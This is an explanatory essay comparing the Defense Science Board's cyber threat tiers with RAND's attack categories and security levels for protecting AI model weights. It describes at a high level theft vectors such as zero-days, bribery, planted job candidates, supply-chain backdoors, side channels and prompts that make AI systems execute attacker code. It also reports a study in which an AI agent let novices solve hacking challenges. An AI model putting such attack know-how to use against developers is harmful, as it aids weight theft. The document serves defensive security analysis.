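# The Defense Science Board's cyber threat tiers and the security of AI model weights

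## The six tiers of the 2013 report

The Defense Science Board (DSB) is a federal committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice on science and technology. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by one of its task forces, studied whether US forces could keep operating under cyber attack. It sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources. The tiers range from people who run malicious code that others wrote (Tier I) to states that combine hacking with spies, physical access and other military and intelligence capabilities (Tier VI). In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a comparable scale for attacks on AI developers, focused on the theft of model weights.

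Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Producing them for a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and skilled work, but they are stored in files that are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A developer can ban a customer who misuses its model over the internet, or tighten the filters that screen requests, but neither measure affects a copy on someone else's machines. The holder can also train the copy further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The developer may not notice the theft, since it still has the original, and it cannot recall the copy.

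To reach such files, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability, which is an exploitable flaw in software, hardware or procedure. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker and the security community have not yet found or fixed, so the victim has no patch to install. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), a paper on systems that adapt while under attack, contrasts zero-days with "N-day" vulnerabilities, which are public but which the victim has not patched in time. The N stands for the number of days between disclosure and attack.

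William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, commissioned the DSB study in May 2011. The task force had 24 members, worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, industry, universities and the national laboratories. Lynn had asked for ways to make military systems more resilient and to measure that resilience, which the members took to mean the ability to keep working acceptably despite disruption. They looked for an existing metric that could predict how secure a system was and found none. The tiers rest on expert judgement. The task force described them in words and illustrated them with a handful of cases rather than deriving them from a count of past attacks.

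That was still more structure than analysis of cyber threats usually had. Rosenzweig (2013), a former Department of Homeland Security official, complained in *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats* that much of it was "episodic and anecdotal". He listed the new method of ranking attackers among the notable parts of the Board's study.

Resilience and secrecy are different goals, and the difference matters when applying the tiers to model weights. A radar network that recovers within the hour has survived an attack, but restoring a developer's systems that quickly does not undo the theft of weights the attacker has already copied. The task force also considered theft, and described "staggering losses" of weapon design information from the Defense Department and its contractors.

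### Known, discovered and created vulnerabilities

The six tiers form three pairs that differ in how attackers obtain vulnerabilities. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly use known vulnerabilities, so they depend on victims who are slow to patch. Those in Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new ones by finding mistakes that the maker overlooked. Those in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities in products that are otherwise well protected, so they do not depend on anyone else's mistakes.

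Cost rises steeply from the lowest tier to the highest. According to the Defense Science Board, ready-made attack toolkits sold for between $40 and $4,000 on web forums and the black market, and let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the victim had not fixed. At the top, creating vulnerabilities takes billions of dollars and years of work. The task force drew the tiers as a pyramid, with a vast number of parties at the base and a few states at the top. It named the United States, China and Russia as examples of countries with Tier V and VI capabilities.

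The pairs also call for different defences, and the task force gave separate advice for each. A patch closes a known vulnerability but does nothing about a flaw that no defender has found. A created vulnerability may already be in the product when the customer receives it.

The report is inconsistent about where Tier II belongs. The executive summary places Tier II, attackers who build their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities, in the bottom pair of tiers. Elsewhere, the task force sorts attackers into three classes and puts these tool builders in the middle class, alongside attackers who discover new vulnerabilities. The summary's grouping is easier to apply and better fits the definitions of the individual tiers.

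| Tier | Who | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Novices, or "script kiddies" | Run code and follow plans that others made, using known exploits | Phishing |
| II | More experienced attackers | Build their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities | Spear-phishing |
| III | Skilled attackers who steal data to sell | Find and use unknown malicious code, and hide it deep in a system | None given |
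| IV | Organised, well-funded criminal or state teams | Discover new vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them | Flame |
| V | States | Plant vulnerabilities in products during design, manufacture or supply | Project GUNMAN (Tier V–VI) |
| VI | States | Run full-spectrum operations, many at a time | Project GUNMAN (Tier V–VI) |

### From borrowed code to professional teams

Tier I attackers rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack. The task force thought they cared as much about bragging as about doing damage. Tier II attackers can write some code of their own and tend to want something specific, such as a company's financial data.

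In phishing, the Tier I example, malicious code arrives in an email from an unknown source. In spear-phishing, the Tier II example, the attacker uses knowledge of the victim to send an attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows. Crude versions use a loose connection, such as a shared social network or employer, while the best impersonate a boss or a close friend. However, these examples rank techniques, while the tier definitions rank attackers, and a far stronger attacker could send the same email.

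The report defines Tier III attackers by both skill and motive. They look for malicious code that defenders do not yet know, and they are adept at installing rootkits, which are programs that hide by intercepting the requests other software makes to the operating system. A rootkit can run among ordinary applications or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It is better hidden in the kernel, which lies beneath all other software, but installing it there requires special access rights. Tier III attackers also target executives and other key users in business and government, to steal personal and corporate data and sell it to other criminals.

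Tier IV attackers also discover new vulnerabilities, but they differ from Tier III mainly in scale. They work in larger, well-organised and well-funded teams of professionals, for a state or a criminal group. By that definition, a gifted individual who finds a zero-day belongs in Tier III, and an organisation that employs people to find zero-days and turn them into working exploits belongs in Tier IV. The task force gave a dollar figure for the nominal investment needed to operate at each tier, but did not specify in its definitions how large a team must be to count as Tier IV.

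The report's example of Tier IV was Flame, a computer virus disclosed in 2012. Flame was placed there because software that complex had most likely required a well-funded professional team. The Defense Science Board's task force applied the same reasoning to a 2008 breach of the Pentagon's classified networks, which the department countered in an operation called BUCKSHOT YANKEE, and judged the software to be of Tier IV sophistication. The breach had begun when somebody plugged in an infected flash drive, which takes no rare skill, so an investigator who knew only about the flash drive would have placed the attacker in much too low a tier.

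### Project GUNMAN and the top two tiers

Tier V consists of states that run an active programme to influence commercial products while companies design, develop or manufacture them, or that can access products in the supply chain. These states can insert malicious software or altered hardware at various points in a system's life and leave it there for later use, which the task force compared to planting a time bomb.

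Tier VI states can mount full-spectrum operations, which combine cyber means with all their other military and intelligence means. They can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an agent physically or electronically close to the target. They use these methods for political, military or economic ends. Scale separates Tier VI from the lower tiers. A state that could carry out only one such operation, given enough time, would not qualify, because Tier VI requires the money, people and equipment to conduct many at once.

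The example for the top pair is a case American officials called Project GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters bugged by Soviet agents were placed in the US Embassy in Moscow and the US Mission in Leningrad. The agents had replaced each machine's comb support bar with a device that looked the same from the outside and transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Soviets received the text as it was typed, so encrypting it afterwards would not have kept it from them.

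The implants were very well engineered. They contained integrated circuits of a design that engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had never seen. They used parts of the typewriter itself as an antenna and sent their data in short bursts to defeat the equipment the Americans used to search for bugs. Other parts of the operation had little to do with electronics. Soviet officials controlled the customs checkpoints and had free access there to machines on their way to the embassy. It also helped the Soviets that they had planted so many microphones in US buildings over the years that the Americans assumed they used only audio devices.

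The United States learned of the bugs only because a friendly intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack warned it. Even then, the search took months. About 25 NSA engineers worked six days a week, using X-rays, and argued over whether an anomaly in the images was a Soviet device or a memory circuit that IBM had added. Understanding how the implant operated took further work.

The Defense Science Board called GUNMAN a "Tier V-VI" threat in the report's text and a Tier VI threat in a picture caption. The evidence better supports "Tier V-VI". Altering hardware on its way to the customer is Tier V work by definition, and the customs access and listening post point towards Tier VI. But sixteen typewriters at two diplomatic posts do not establish that the Soviet Union could run many such operations at once.

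The task force thought a modern version of GUNMAN "very feasible". An attacker could replace the silicon die inside a processor's packaging with a subversive one. The chip would pass its tests and behave normally until it received a trigger, such as a particular input or a set of geographic coordinates. It would then leak information, give wrong results or destroy itself. The attacker could place it in one chosen machine or in a whole batch during manufacture. Experts who had an X-ray image of the much simpler GUNMAN circuits still disagreed about what it showed, and by 2013 a complex chip held more than two billion transistors.

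### Inferring the attacker from the attack

The task force attached three cautions to its higher tiers, and each of them limits what a victim can conclude from a single incident.

Strong attackers usually try lower-tier exploits first, partly to avoid exposing their best techniques and partly because a crude attack blends in with all the others. In the military's own exercises, red teams, the groups that play the attacker, invariably got into Defense Department networks with Tier I and II methods, including tools that anyone could download. They often did so much damage that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. A state facing the same networks would have had little reason to use a zero-day. The technique used in an attack therefore indicates at most the attacker's minimum tier, and a phishing message in the inbox of an AI developer's employee could come from any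 of the six tiers.

The second caution weakens even the lower limit. States may employ criminal groups or other outsiders as proxies, which gives middle-tier organisations access to higher-tier capabilities. The task force expected this especially in countries that separate the state from private business less firmly than the United States does. A Tier V implant is therefore good evidence that a Tier V state made it, but much weaker evidence of who used it or chose the target. Low-tier attackers can also pick up sophisticated tools once somebody else has developed and exposed them, and a zero-day becomes an N-day as soon as it is public. An exploit that suggested a professional team in January may no longer do so by June, so an investigator has to check what was publicly known on the day of the attack.

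The third caution concerns scale, which cannot be judged from a single incident. The task force allowed that Tier VI methods could arguably penetrate almost any target given enough time, but each such operation is slow, complicated and expensive. A Tier VI state differs from a Tier V state in how many of these operations it can sustain at once. A company that uncovers a bribed employee and a tampered server has learned that its opponent can combine human and technical means and thought the company worth the expense. The company cannot tell from this whether it is the only target or one of fifty. Somebody has to compare cases across many victims to find out, and the victims have to share what they know, as the service that warned the Americans about the typewriters did.

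## RAND's five categories of attack on AI developers

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) tried to give AI developers and governments a shared way to discuss how much security a model needs. It ranks attacks by operational capacity (OC), which covers the people, time, money, infrastructure and access available to an operation. The five categories run from OC1 (one person with a few days and $1,000) to OC5 (1,000 people with years of work and $1 billion).

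| Category | People and time | Budget up to | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; the insider starts with significant access |
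| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

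These figures are points of comparison, so an operation belongs in OC3 if it is roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, however many people take part. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5.

The budgets exclude what the attacker already owns. The OC4 budget comes to $100,000 per person for 100 people working for a year, which would cover little beyond salaries. A state can operate on that budget because it has already paid for its tools and its access to communications networks. For this reason, RAND warned against judging an attack by the price of its parts. An exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, which is half the budget of an OC3 operation. A state that already has one can reuse it for very little money, though each use risks exposing it.

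### Ranking operations instead of attackers

Each category classifies individual operations, so the same attacker can appear in several. A capable criminal group that attacks many companies at once, hoping that some have weak security, is running an OC2 operation at most. The same group may reach OC3 when it spends months on one target. Names such as "cybercrime syndicates" are only examples, and the definitions take precedence.

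RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserved OC5 for the handful of operations those states care about most. Press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 fit the estimate for OC4, although the count does not show how large each operation was. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the RAND study's lead author described OC4 as the "quantity-over-quality version" of a leading state's operations and compared OC5 to its special forces. An AI developer therefore has to judge how badly a state wants its weights, as well as what that state could do.

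Each category includes the capabilities of every category below it. Real attackers do not fit this ranking exactly, since a small group may have a rare skill and a large one may have no way into a particular company. RAND accepted this loss of detail to keep a single scale. It advised developers to pick the category closest to the attacker they expect and adjust their defences where the two differ.

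OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher and a gang of ten professional hackers. RAND grouped them because robust defences against either cost about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris another reason: both can get past the outer defences, the researcher by already being inside and the gang by using zero-days, so the company needs more defences behind the outer ones. The recommended protection against OC3 combines the measures for both, so a developer worried only about its own staff would be following some advice meant for stopping gangs.

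### Thirty-eight ways of getting closer to the weights

The study reports 32 expert interviews in its methods chapter and 31 in its conclusion. The breakdown adds up to 32: six government security specialists, six people from the information security industry, eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, six other senior staff at those companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half of the interviewees therefore worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. RAND developed its categories in consultation with experts, and its description of that process does not mention the Defense Science Board's tiers, so the two scales can only be said to resemble each other.

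The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting an unpatched flaw. They included most of these because there was evidence that attackers had used them successfully on real systems. RAND also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few advanced state methods that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

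The vectors fall into nine groups. Four concern ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for example by finding a poorly protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as prompts that make a system run the attacker's code. The other four cover unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, coercing or planting people.

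A side-channel attack extracts secrets from a machine's physical by-products, such as heat, noise or power use. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of RSA, a widely known form of encryption. Squaring a number uses a different amount of electricity from multiplying two numbers, so an attacker who tracks the power use can break the encryption within minutes. Attacks through suppliers can reach many victims at once. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, an espionage group believed to work for Russia put a backdoor into the company's software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion.

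To score the vectors, RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them draft scores and invited objections, then brought them together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND rejected claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not do something they had repeatedly done. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, each published score is a rounded estimate of the experts' central view rather than an exact average. Seeing the draft scores may also have biased the experts' answers towards them.

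The experts agreed far more about attackers in OC1 to OC3 than about those in OC4 and OC5. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year and know a fair amount about OC3, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about the most capable attackers. Some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, and others thought no physically possible defense would. Nevo thinks known breaches rule out the first view, and that the second is somewhat too pessimistic because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted.

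Secrecy explains part of this gap. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a tally of known cases would make such attacks look rarer and harder than they are. Experts' opinions also varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. Side-channel attacks and large stockpiles of zero-days were especially contentious. Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific vectors.

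### What the feasibility scores measure

A feasibility score is an estimate of how likely one operation of a given category is to succeed with a given attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

The scores estimate the odds of a successful attack on an average technology company with only widely available defences, equivalent to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. For attack vectors meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence. The study gives no scores for a developer with much better security.

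An attack succeeds if it makes direct progress towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. Running code on a company device counts if it opens a path towards the weights, but not if it is a random device with no useful permissions. A score of 5 for bribery therefore does not mean that a bribe has an 80% chance of delivering the model.

The estimates combine whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. Unwillingness presumably explains the low scores for military takeover (1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5), since a major power's army could seize an office building. RAND mostly had in mind a foreign state trying to copy the weights secretly, so the scores are too low for a developer whose own government might act against it.

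It is unclear which actor in each category the scores describe, and this affects the OC3 column in particular. A note to the scores describes an arbitrary actor from each category, but the fuller explanation specifies the actor most capable of the attack in question. The fuller explanation is the better guide, because RAND gave its definitions to the experts while they were scoring. On that reading, the OC3 column reflects an insider's access for one vector and a syndicate's technical skill for another, although no single attacker need have both.

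The following table gives at least one vector from each group. The last column applies the rule for assigning defences to security levels.

| Group | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences enter at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Credentials | Social engineering, or tricking people into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
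| Undermining access control | Deliberate backdoors in algorithms, protocols or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | SL4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| AI-specific | Prompts that trigger code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Data or network access | Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Physical access | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |
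| Suppliers | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Human intelligence | Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

OC5 operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, OC4 operations on nine and OC3 operations on two. The two that OC3 attackers can almost count on are social engineering and expanding access they already have, for instance by turning an ordinary account into an administrator's.

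### From scores to security levels

Security levels (SLs) classify defences by the attacks they should withstand. SL1 should probably stop amateur attempts (OC1), SL2 most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2), SL3 crime syndicates or insiders (OC3), and SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4). For SL5, RAND set a looser standard, asking only for a plausible case that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5).

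For each level, RAND compiled a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. SL1 includes multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. SL2 requires the company to keep weights only on servers and off local devices, and SL3 requires authorised staff to access them through software that hinders copying. SL4 and SL5 add isolation from other networks and much heavier physical security. A company could implement every measure on a list and still fall short of the level if it left another route of attack open, and RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a compliance standard.

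The scores help determine the security level at which each defence first appears. A defence against a given vector is introduced at the lowest level whose corresponding attackers score above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 attackers (at most a 20% chance of success), 4 for OC3 and OC4 (60–80%) and 5 for OC5. Defences against it are therefore introduced at SL3, and the SL3 benchmark includes a programme for detecting and deterring insider threats.

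Planting a job candidate means getting one's own agent hired. The scores for OC1 to OC5 are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. OC4 attackers are the first above the cut-off, with a 40–60% chance of success, so the defences begin at SL4, which strengthens the insider-threat programme and adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. The estimates imply that a crime syndicate can often bribe an existing employee but can seldom get its own agent hired, though either would give it a disloyal employee inside the company.

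Applied to the full list, the rule puts ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. OC3 adds the most vectors, and attackers below state level score above 1 on 29 of the 38. The study's text gives eight vectors that are beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, while the RAND scores show nine, counting military takeover.

The rule determines when a defence first appears, but not how strong it must be. The SL5 benchmark is long, although the rule alone would add only protection against soldiers. OC5 attackers are also better at many of the methods that OC4 attackers can use. For example, the score for reaching a network that is physically disconnected from others rises from 2 to 4. RAND therefore adjusted the benchmarks through repeated consultation, considering how measures interact and the need for backup when one fails.

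*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, applied this framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5, listed 44 attack vectors, and renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set for insights. Experts in the study rated several routes, including risks from former employees, as feasible even for OC1 attackers. The same capacity categories can apply to different assets, but each asset needs its own feasibility scores because, for example, an insight can leak in a conversation, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

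### Repeated attempts

A score of 1 is easy to mistake for safety. It covers every probability from almost nothing to 20%, and it applies to one operation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to about 89% if each attempt has a 20% chance, the top of the band, and falls to about 10% if each has a 1% chance. All three cases have the same score, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which one it faces.

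Independence is a strong assumption. If ten groups all rely on the same software flaw and the company has already fixed it, all ten fail. If all the attempts succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would stay at 10%. Attempts that use different flaws are closer to independent. A failed attempt may also affect later ones by teaching the attacker something or alerting the defender.

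The same arithmetic applies to trusted staff. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a company that gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98% confident that any given one of them would not steal the weights. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one theft is almost two in three.

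A theft that takes several steps is less likely to succeed. An operation that needs three independent successes, each with a 70% chance, completes all of them only about 34% of the time. The feasibility scores measure progress along a single vector, so the 65% in the earlier example is the chance that somebody gets closer to the weights, and the chance that somebody steals them may be much lower.

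A developer estimating overall risk therefore needs to know how many attempts to expect, which an OC category does not specify. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used OC1 to OC5 to describe attackers but separately estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage, then combined these into an expected yearly loss. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors in one scenario, they disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage, which the feasibility scores leave out, than about the probabilities.

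RAND's 2024 scores described feasibility at the time, and AI can change both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific ones. Exploiting known but unpatched flaws was not among them, but it has become much easier for novices. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, repeated a set of hacking challenges that people had struggled with even when they had 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work. Using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, they solved each challenge in under an hour. The prompts required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the whole set cost less than $20, compared with an OC1 budget of $1,000.

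The challenges had no defenders who could notice an intrusion and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues pointed out that AI may be helping defenders too. Still, the 2024 scores of 3 for OC1 and 4 for OC2 on flaws with an available patch are probably too low now. The category definitions should stay useful for longer because they compare an operation with what a team of a given size could do. So one person whose AI agents match the work of ten experienced professionals over several months is running an OC3 operation.

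## Where the two scales agree and differ

No document shows that RAND took its categories from the Defense Science Board, although an indirect link runs through a data standard called STIX.

### The link through STIX

RAND's 2024 report never mentions the Board in its text or notes. It names other influences, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards institute NIST and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It also compares its security levels with three narrower schemes, which are ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems, FIPS 140-3 for encryption modules and SLSA for software supply chains.

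A single note links the two scales. RAND lists the ways attackers vary (funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure) and refers the reader to OASIS's *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1* (2017), a standard format for exchanging information about threats. The standard's *Threat Actor Sophistication* vocabulary grades attackers by skill. Its "expert", "innovator" and "strategic" levels repeat the Board's definitions of Tiers III, IV and V almost word for word. For example, "innovator" and Tier IV both refer to "professionals working in teams to discover new vulnerabilities and develop exploits".

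Such close agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Board's report came out four years before the standard, so the standard's editors either borrowed from it or used a source the task force had also used. Whether RAND drew on the shared wording is much less clear. RAND cited STIX only for how attackers vary, and its definitions of OC1 to OC5 contain none of the shared phrases. They also don't mention discovering or creating vulnerabilities, which is the basis of the Board's tiers. RAND's researchers may still have known of the tiers without citing them, and the government security specialists they interviewed may well have known them.

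### An approximate match

Neither the Board nor RAND has published a conversion between the scales or endorsed the matches below, which come only from comparing the definitions.

| Tier | Nearest category | Fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | OC1 | Good | OC1 also covers experienced hackers who attack at random |
| II | OC1 or OC2 | Fair | Some OC2 attackers can find zero-days |
| III | OC2 or OC3 | Doubtful | The tier does not specify how many people work together, or for how long |
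| IV | OC3 or OC4 | Doubtful | The tier combines criminal and state teams, which RAND mostly separates |
| V | OC4 or OC5 | Doubtful | Criminals can plant some vulnerabilities too |
| VI | OC4 and OC5 | Fair | The same state runs operations in both categories |
| None | OC3 (insiders) | None | An insider may not need a vulnerability |

OC2 includes attackers from both Tier II and Tier III. RAND estimated that an OC2 operation has a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day. Under the Board's definitions, a lone hacker who can do this belongs in Tier III rather than Tier II, though hackers in both tiers may have the same few weeks and $10,000. Attackers who can't discover a zero-day may still be able to buy and use one, and RAND reports market prices of between $10,000 and $2.5 million each.

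The Flame virus, the Board's example of Tier IV, shows why that tier extends into OC4. RAND describes how Flame's makers forged a certificate that seemed to come from Microsoft by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an algorithm that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. RAND expected only a few capable states to succeed in attacking foundational encryption, so such an attack would point to OC4 or above. But academics had publicly demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008, so the technique alone does not establish that a state was responsible.

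Tier V is harder to match because "creating vulnerabilities" covers tasks of very different difficulty. The Defense Science Board reserved the tier for states, but it also reported that criminals routinely put altered card readers into cash machines. RAND gives a software example from 2018, when code that stole Bitcoin got into an open-source package and went unnoticed for nearly two months, during which people downloaded the package eight million times. Neither attack needed billions of dollars. Weakening an encryption standard or an access-control product is much harder, and RAND gave even OC5 operations only a 20–40% chance of exploiting such a deliberate backdoor. Only this harder work resembles the Board's description of Tier V.

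The scales agree best on Project GUNMAN, which the Board put in Tier V–VI. The implants it uncovered used circuits that were new to NSA engineers, which fits the OC5 requirement for expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

### One state, many operations

The Board separated Tier VI from Tier V by how many operations a state can run at once, while RAND reserved OC5 for the operations that the strongest states consider most important. A Tier VI state can therefore run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones.

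At the upper limits of RAND's definitions, 100 OC4 operations would occupy 10,000 people for a year and cost $1 billion. Five OC5 operations would occupy another 5,000 people for several years and cost up to $5 billion. These rough figures are within reach of a major power. RAND notes that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. By headcount alone, that many people could staff 1,750 OC4 operations. A shortage of rare expertise, or a state's reluctance to risk exposing valuable tools, is more likely to limit the number of operations.

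North Korea is harder to classify. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400–800 million a year on cyber operations, enough for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at the full budget of $10 million each. The Board never specified how many simultaneous operations a Tier VI state must be able to run, so the estimate isn't enough to determine whether North Korea qualifies.

The difference between concurrency and priority reflects what each organisation wanted to protect. The Board was advising a department with a vast number of networked systems, which an enemy might attack all at once in a war. An AI developer has far fewer systems that hold its weights. It matters a great deal to the developer whether the state has made it a top priority. Simultaneous attacks on other companies matter little to it, except that they may compete for the same specialists.

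### Why cost is a poor measure for states

The two scales' dollar figures also measure different things. The Board's are the nominal investment needed to operate at a tier, while RAND's are the budget for a single operation. A state may therefore need to invest billions to reach Tier V but spend very little on its next attack.

Suppose that an exploit costs *F* to develop and *m* to use, and that each use has a probability *q* of exposing it, after which the attacker has to develop another. On average, the exploit lasts for 1/*q* uses, so the average cost per use is

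*qF* + *m*.

In RAND's example, a browser exploit costs $500,000. If each use costs another $5,000, an attacker who uses the exploit once pays $505,000. If each use also carries a 2% risk of exposure, an attacker who keeps using the exploit until it is exposed pays an average of $15,000 per use. While it remains secret, each additional use costs only $5,000. A company that assumes nobody would pay half a million dollars to attack it overlooks attackers who can spread that price over many attacks.

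Exploits can stay secret for a long time. RAND cites a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding the same flaw. RAND also thought a state that had broken an encryption scheme could feasibly use the break 10,000 times a year, although each use would add to the risk of discovery. A tool's purchase price is therefore a poor guide to how often a state will use it.

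### Insiders, proxies and phishing

A disgruntled researcher with access to the weights may not need to exploit any flaw, so the tiers are of little use in assessing this threat. The researcher could have only Tier I hacking skills and still steal weights that a Tier VI state wants. The Board mainly treated insiders as people whom a state recruits, bribes or blackmails. RAND put such a researcher in OC3 and called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only SL2.

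RAND's answer is less clear when somebody is manipulating the researcher. A recruiter can hide who they work for and pretend to represent a cause the employee already supports, such as slowing AI progress. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, was recruited on ideological grounds, as she opposed US policy towards Central America. A researcher acting alone belongs in OC3, but one recruited by a foreign intelligence service is part of a larger operation, probably OC4 or OC5, and may not know it. The company might see the same files copied from the same account in either case.

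A criminal group that borrows a state's tools is hard to place on either scale. The Board accepted that proxies gain higher-tier capabilities, but did not say whether they also move up a tier. On RAND's scale, the group's level depends on what the state lends. RAND stressed that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50, because monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop the first but not the second. Ten criminals with one borrowed exploit still look like OC3. If the state also gives them a steady supply of exploits, intercepted communications and protection from arrest, the operation is closer to OC4.

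The group may also help the state. A briefing by SOC ACE (2025), a British research programme on organised crime, found that states increasingly give such work to outsiders with niche skills, physical access and a higher tolerance for risk. Burglars who do not mind getting caught may attempt a break-in that an intelligence officer would refuse. A joint operation can therefore be more dangerous than either partner's rank suggests.

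States also use plain phishing, and SC Media, a trade publication, notes that some of their operations use commodity malware and well-known techniques. RAND attributes the theft of tens of millions of US government personnel records to a group based in China, and says the attackers probably got in through social engineering, using a subcontractor's credentials. Judged by that first step alone, the attack would rank near the bottom of either scale.

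Both scales avoid rating an attacker only by the tools it has used so far, but in different ways. For the Board, a Tier VI state that sends a crude email is still a Tier VI state. On RAND's scale, if the email is the first step in an operation by 100 people with a year to spend on one company, the operation is OC4 from the start, even if nobody has yet used an advanced tool. If the same state sends the email to thousands of companies and pursues whoever replies, the initial campaign may be only OC1 or OC2. RAND's rating better reflects the immediate danger, while the Board's accounts for the state's ability to return with more resources.

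### Small groups with capable AI

AI assistance weakens the connection between a group's size and what it can do. Sperisen and colleagues solved hacking challenges for less than $20. The challenges had no active defenders, but the results show that a small budget and an inexperienced operator are no longer good evidence of low technical ability.

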